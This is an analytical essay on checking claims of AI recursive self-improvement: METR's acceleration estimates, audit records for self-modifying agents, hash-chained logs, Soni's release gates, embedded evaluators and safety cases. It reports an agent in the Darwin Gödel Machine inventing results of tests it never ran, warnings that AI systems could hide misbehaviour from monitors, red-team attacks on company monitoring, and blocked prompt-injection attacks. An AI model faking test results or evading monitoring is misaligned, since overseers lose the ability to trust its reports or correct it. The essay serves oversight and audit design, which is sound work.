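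Careful people changing their minds after seeing private data is some evidence for the higher estimates. But METR described much of that data as open to several interpretations, which would be unexpected if it clearly favoured those estimates. The surprise shows that earlier forecasts were too low, but not how far the trend will continue.

He also argues, without relying on any forecast, that outsiders who watch public releases see an acceleration only after it has happened, because companies use their unreleased models for research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". If the August report already understated the acceleration when it appeared, public warnings can arrive late even when a company publishes them regularly.

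The forecasts are the weakest part of the case. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extends Anthropic's data, in which the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Todd projects that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI tends to take over the easiest work first, and Anthropic relied on its own models to judge their progress. Progress on the remaining work could also be uneven, since OpenAI's figures show agents succeeding three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing some kinds of code.

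### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may not keep rising. A company that gives every researcher a good AI assistant might double its pace once and then stay at that pace.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* about a paper that models this question. A simplified version shows what matters. Suppose each doubling of the models' capability multiplies the effective amount of research effort by $m$, while the next doubling takes $h$ times as much effort as the last. Then the time between doublings changes each time by a factor of

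$$\frac{h}{m}.$$

Suppose $h$ is 1.5 at two companies. At the first, $m$ is 1.2, so each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, and after five rounds a doubling takes about three times as long as at first. At the second, $m$ is 1.8, so each doubling takes 17% less time, and after five rounds a doubling takes 40% as long. Both companies benefit from AI, and a survey of their researchers could give the same answers in the first year, but only the second has feedback strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. The ratio $\ln m / \ln h$ corresponds to $r$, the returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues estimated from past data, and it too must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

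While AI mainly assists people, $m$ is likely to be small, because better models speed up only part of the work. If a quarter of the work still needs people or long training runs, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole at most four times as fast. The feedback fades as the speedup nears that limit, unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining quarter. METR's comment that autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role therefore matters more for the long run than the present doubling.

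Anthropic and OpenAI add computing power and staff every year, which can keep progress steady or even speed it up when $m$ is below $h$. Someone who saw only the index would then mistake the effect of growing budgets for self-sustaining feedback. METR's finding about training compute rules out one version of this error at Anthropic for the past year, but money can also buy people, data and experiments.

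The available data don't yet show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. METR needed scores from unreleased models to detect any change in the rate, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide even for that single change. Detecting a further change within the past year would take many more models or much more precise scores. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. To help show whether progress is still speeding up, that analysis would have to give the rate of progress for several successive models, along with the staff, computing power and AI assistance that went into each.

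## Keeping a record that an outsider can check

Outsiders can check claims about a self-improving system only if its operators saved the evidence for each decision while it was running. A final score and a copy of the last version are not enough, because they leave out the failed candidates, the resources spent on them, and how often the operators changed the tests.

### What an auditor has to be able to do

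The auditor first rebuilds the lineage by applying every accepted change, in order, to the first version. The result should exactly match the code now in use. If it doesn't, something changed the system without going through the gate.

The auditor then repeats a sample of the acceptance decisions, by rescoring the answers both versions gave at the time or by running both versions again. Rescoring should reproduce the logged results exactly. Rerunning tests whether the gain was real, but the results will differ somewhat because agents' answers vary between runs. Even honest acceptances will tend to look weaker the second time, because candidates that scored well by luck were more likely to be accepted. The auditor should therefore judge the new runs by their total across the sample.

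The auditor has to choose the sample, and it can't be too small. If 10 of 200 logged decisions are false, a random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 60 raises that to 97%.

Rejected candidates matter because an outsider needs to know how many edits the operators tried to judge whether an accepted one passed by luck. A worthless edit has a 1 in 256 chance of winning all 8 disagreements, but if they tried 200 such edits, the chance that at least one did so is 54%. Rejections also show which edits fixed one failure but damaged something else, as many did in the study by Tayebati and colleagues.

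Finally, the auditor tests the claim on tasks that are new to the system, choosing them after the operators have frozen the version and stated the claim. If the base model's owner has retired it by then, the auditor can still rescore saved answers, but needs a stored copy of the model to run the system again.

### One record, filled in

The table shows a complete record for an invented candidate, the search tool from the bug-fixing example. The gate uses PACE's bets, in which each win multiplies a running total by 1.5 and each loss halves it.

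| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | No. 47, logged on day 12 before testing began |
| Parent | Version 31 (generation 3), also the incumbent |
| Exact change | Stored patch: 38 lines for a search tool and one sentence of instructions |
| Reason given | In 14 of 22 failed runs, the agent ran out of steps while opening files one by one. Predicted effect: more fixes in large codebases |
| New permissions | None |
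| Base model | Exact release, stored weights and sampling settings, the same for both versions |
| Tests and gate | Bug set 3 and gate program 2.1, both fixed on day 0. Accept when the total reaches 20 |
| Paired results | 71 tasks: both solved 31, neither solved 24, only the candidate solved 13, only the parent solved 3. Total: 24.3 |
| Safety results | Refused 476 of 500 harmful requests (parent 478, fixed anchor version 480), within both limits |
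| Budget spent | $15 to write the change, $830 for 142 test runs, 20 minutes of an engineer's time |
| Decision | Accepted as generation 4 |
| Decided by | Gate program. A named engineer approved the release |
| Later rollback | Day 53: operators restored version 31 and withdrew six descendants, because the tool skipped files with security settings |

An auditor can recompute the total, $1.5^{13} \times 0.5^3 \approx 24.3$, and look at the three tasks the change broke. The stated reason is only the proposer's account, but the auditor can test the prediction attached to it. If the 13 wins came mostly from small codebases, the tool helped for some other reason, or the wins were luck.

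The permissions row covers changes that pass every test by giving the agent more power. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* treats each change an agent makes to itself as a high-risk pull request, a proposed code change that needs approval before it joins the main program. One of its three gates penalizes any expansion of the agent's model, tools, memory, data access or autonomy.

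The operators should log the rollback as a new entry linked to the old one, so nobody has to edit the original. In this example, the auditor would have found nothing wrong on day 20, but the record was useful on day 53, when it showed which six later versions had inherited the fault.

Some existing systems keep part of such a record. In the harness that Tayebati and colleagues built, each accepted rule comes with the case, measure and improvement that justified it, and the agent has no tool that can edit this record. Sengupta's gate issues a certificate for each accepted change, set against a fixed error budget. An auditor who saw only the certificates for accepted changes would not know how many candidates failed.

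### Fixing the gate and the claim first

Before the run produces its first candidate, the operators should write down the gate, the claim and the rule for ending the run. Otherwise they can choose whichever test makes the result look best. Suppose they track ten independent measures and the system has not improved on any of them. If each has a 5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A report that mentions only a measure with a false gain would look like an ordinary success.

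A claim fixed in advance might be: "After 200 candidates or $150,000, whichever comes first, the latest accepted version will solve at least 5 percentage points more of 400 new tasks than version 0, with the same model and the same budget per task." It specifies the version, the comparison and the stopping point, so researchers can't end a disappointing run early or extend it until the results look better.

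Operators will sometimes have to change a gate during a run, for example because a test rejects correct answers. They can do this openly by logging the old rule, the new rule and the reason, and by rescoring the incumbent under the new rule.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To protect a log, the operators calculate the fingerprint of each record $r_i$ together with the previous fingerprint:

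$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

If someone later alters record 12, $h_{12}$ and every fingerprint after it no longer match. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider should receive the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key approved an entry.

Hashes can also show that the gate was fixed in advance. The operators can publish the hash of a secret test set before the run and reveal the tests afterward, so that anyone can confirm the tests did not change. If the tests are short enough to guess, the operators should add a long random string before hashing, because otherwise a reader could hash likely texts until one matched.

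None of this shows that the entries were true when somebody wrote them. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes invented the results of tests it had never run, and a hash chain would have protected those results as well as real ones. A chain also doesn't reveal a candidate that nobody logged. Numbering each candidate before testing helps, and so does comparing the log with the computing bill. If the logged tests account for $150,000 and the bill is $400,000, the auditor can ask what the other $250,000 paid for.

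The machine that writes the log needs protection too. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A week later METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and that the tools for observing them should count as security-critical. Its staff had already found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, after spending three weeks attacking each company's system, with Redwood Research joining them for OpenAI's.

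### The minimum evidence for each claim

An auditor also has to know which claim the record is supposed to support.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common substitute | What the substitute fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is better at its tasks | First and latest versions on new tasks, with the same base model and the same budget per task, and enough tasks to rule out luck | The best score on the tasks that guided the search | Whether the gain survives on tasks that played no part in choosing the winner |
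| The system is better at producing improvements | An early and a late improver, both frozen, each given the same starting agent and total budget in several runs, with the resulting agents scored on new tasks | A score that rises from generation to generation | Whether the improver changed at all, since one unchanged improver's edits also add up |
| The improvement compounds | Gain per unit of total resources over several successive generations, on a scale without a ceiling, with no stronger model brought in from outside | A benchmark index that rises faster than before, or staff estimates of their own speed | Whether the gains feed the next gains, or come from more money, people and computing power |

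### Release gates written before the code

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) applies the idea of fixing the gate in advance to a whole product. Soni argues that developers should write an automatic acceptance test for each new capability before building it. Each test has to check a claim that a measurement could disprove, and each release has to pass all the earlier tests as well as its own.

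Alongside the gates, Soni sets out six standing invariants, rules that every release must keep:

- an action can reach the outside world only through one control program, which issues a single-use permit for it
- the system may make its own policy stricter, but only a person may make it looser
- every decision, by a person or a model, goes into a hash-chained log
- the control program works with fingerprints of content, so it need not store the content itself
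- a capability that is switched off costs nothing
- the acceptance test exists before the feature

Soni applied the method to his own open-source agent software, Antahkarana. The abstract posted on 11 July for *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* refers to seven gates, but the full text describes six, numbered G7 to G12.

| Gate | Claim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Operators can reconstruct any past step and roll back within a second | Replays matched and rollback worked |
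| G8 | Instructions planted in the agent's inputs never cause a real action | Blocked 432 of 432 attacks |
| G9 | The system can tune its own alarm without loosening it | Missed detections fell from 50–67% to zero on three test sets, with no false alarms |
| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one step | No actions after a stop |
| G11 | Customers' data stay separate and log tampering is traceable | Blocked reading across customers and located tampering to the exact record |
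| G12 | No action bypasses the control program, even when the system changes its own policy | No bypass in any of the 291 states of a small model |

The most useful idea in the paper is to test the checkers themselves. For each property that a checker verifies, Soni also supplies a deliberately broken model, and the checker has to catch the fault. A checker that approves everything because of a bug would therefore fail. Auditors could test acceptance gates the same way, by submitting a candidate they know is bad.

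The loop's rules for policy changes are sensible too. The system must predict how each change will affect a set of recorded cases, and the change fails if the prediction is wrong. In the one change Soni reports in detail, the system lowered its score threshold for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59. It adopted the change automatically because it made the policy stricter.

However, his own system is a weak test of the method. He took it through six more releases and reports that the original safety properties held every time, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But the program checks a small model of the coordination logic, and a new feature that doesn't touch this model will pass almost automatically. Soni replays logs of the software's behaviour through the model to keep the two consistent, although the million logs behind the main result were synthetic. He describes exhaustive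 checks for only three of the six original properties. Two of those three, that a stopped agent stays stopped and that a permit works only once, aren't listed separately among the standing invariants, so an outsider would struggle to tell exactly which properties held across the releases.

Blocking all 432 attacks is a good result, but even if they were a fair sample of real attacks, up to 0.7% of attacks could still succeed. There is less evidence about self-improvement. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one candidate that only raised the model's confidence and one that lowered its accuracy. The gate requires a strict gain, but Soni describes no allowance for luck, so it may have the same weakness as the greedy gates described earlier.

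Soni acknowledges that all the results are self-graded. He plans both a long production run with thresholds fixed beforehand and an open challenge for outside attackers, but had completed neither when he wrote. He has released the software, and one command repeats the central check, which is more than most developers offer. To test whether the method makes systems safer, another team would have to use it on different software, ideally with a comparison team that doesn't use it.

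### Evaluators inside the companies

At AI companies, outside checks depend mostly on agreements about access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 14 October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

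Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

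These terms are better than those for METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, where Anthropic could remove anything non-public. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the study began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank doesn't choose its inspectors. Some experts doubt the evaluators' independence for this reason. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what outsiders could publish.

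With employee-level access, an evaluator could do much of what an auditor needs to do, such as tracing which model helped build which. But the published terms don't require the company to keep the necessary records or to run a swap experiment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to covering several generations. It assesses companies instead of single models and is meant to be repeated, and METR collected private information for it about trends in the pace of progress. But participation was voluntary, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

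### Safety cases and audit laws

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

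OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development. It names two reviewing bodies, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so outsiders have to trust the company's account of both the evidence and the verdict. Reviewing each model by itself could also miss a slow decline across several models, a problem that a fixed anchor solves in a smaller loop.

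On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity scores would at least allow successive models to be compared on one scale. But OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code and nobody outside can verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. An outside body could make the scores comparable between companies by running every company's models on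 the same private texts.

Legislators have also taken up audits, in measures such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405. How much an audit law helps with checking claims of self-improvement depends on what it requires the auditor to examine. If a company's safety policy doesn't require comparing generations, an auditor could thoroughly check whether the company follows that policy without ever making the comparison.

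In its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI calls for a federal framework similar to SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI also asks CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop standards for independent assessments that would give policymakers "ongoing visibility into progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). CAISI would recommend measures but could not block a release. In September, OpenAI proposed international standards for the same kind of measurement, again without licensing or compulsory review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

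OpenAI's blueprint, still only a proposal, comes closest of these plans to calling for evidence across generations, because an ongoing assessment would have to cover successive models. None of the company arrangements (METR's access, Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's safety cases) requires a company to show how an early and a late model compare at making improvements.

### Secrecy and partial remedies

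Companies have real reasons not to publish everything. McCandlish's objection to revealing what drives a speed-up applies even more strongly to a full record, which would contain the exact changes. Publishing the tests would spoil them, and logs can contain customers' data or working attacks on other people's computers.

Giving the material to an auditor carries some risk too. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) says that outside experts advise it on security and that it conducts tests and audits at least once a year.

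One remedy is to let the auditor see the original and judge the redactions in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the company. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. When METR thought some hidden evidence was important, it asked for a summary, and the final report described the kind of estimate Anthropic had shared. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions behind its argument, but could not publish the answers.

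The method works less well when a company leaves evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on private evaluations and a staff survey but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, so METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. METR's later study of AI's effect on research speed included a table of the important evidence and of what METR could discuss, according to the German version on uncutnews.ch. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted content.

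Companies could also publish totals without revealing their methods. Outsiders could learn a lot about the role of luck in the results from the number of candidates tried and accepted, the share that operators later rolled back, and the cost of the whole run, but almost nothing about how to copy a change. A company could publish fingerprints of the detailed records now and the records themselves two years later, when the methods are worth less to competitors. That would be too late to help with a decision about this year's model, but it would discourage false entries, because the company would know that people would eventually read them.

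Until then, the public has to rely on whoever has seen the records. A second evaluator with equal access, chosen by someone other than the company, could draw its own sample of decisions and rerun them. The two evaluators could then report any disagreement without revealing the company's training methods.
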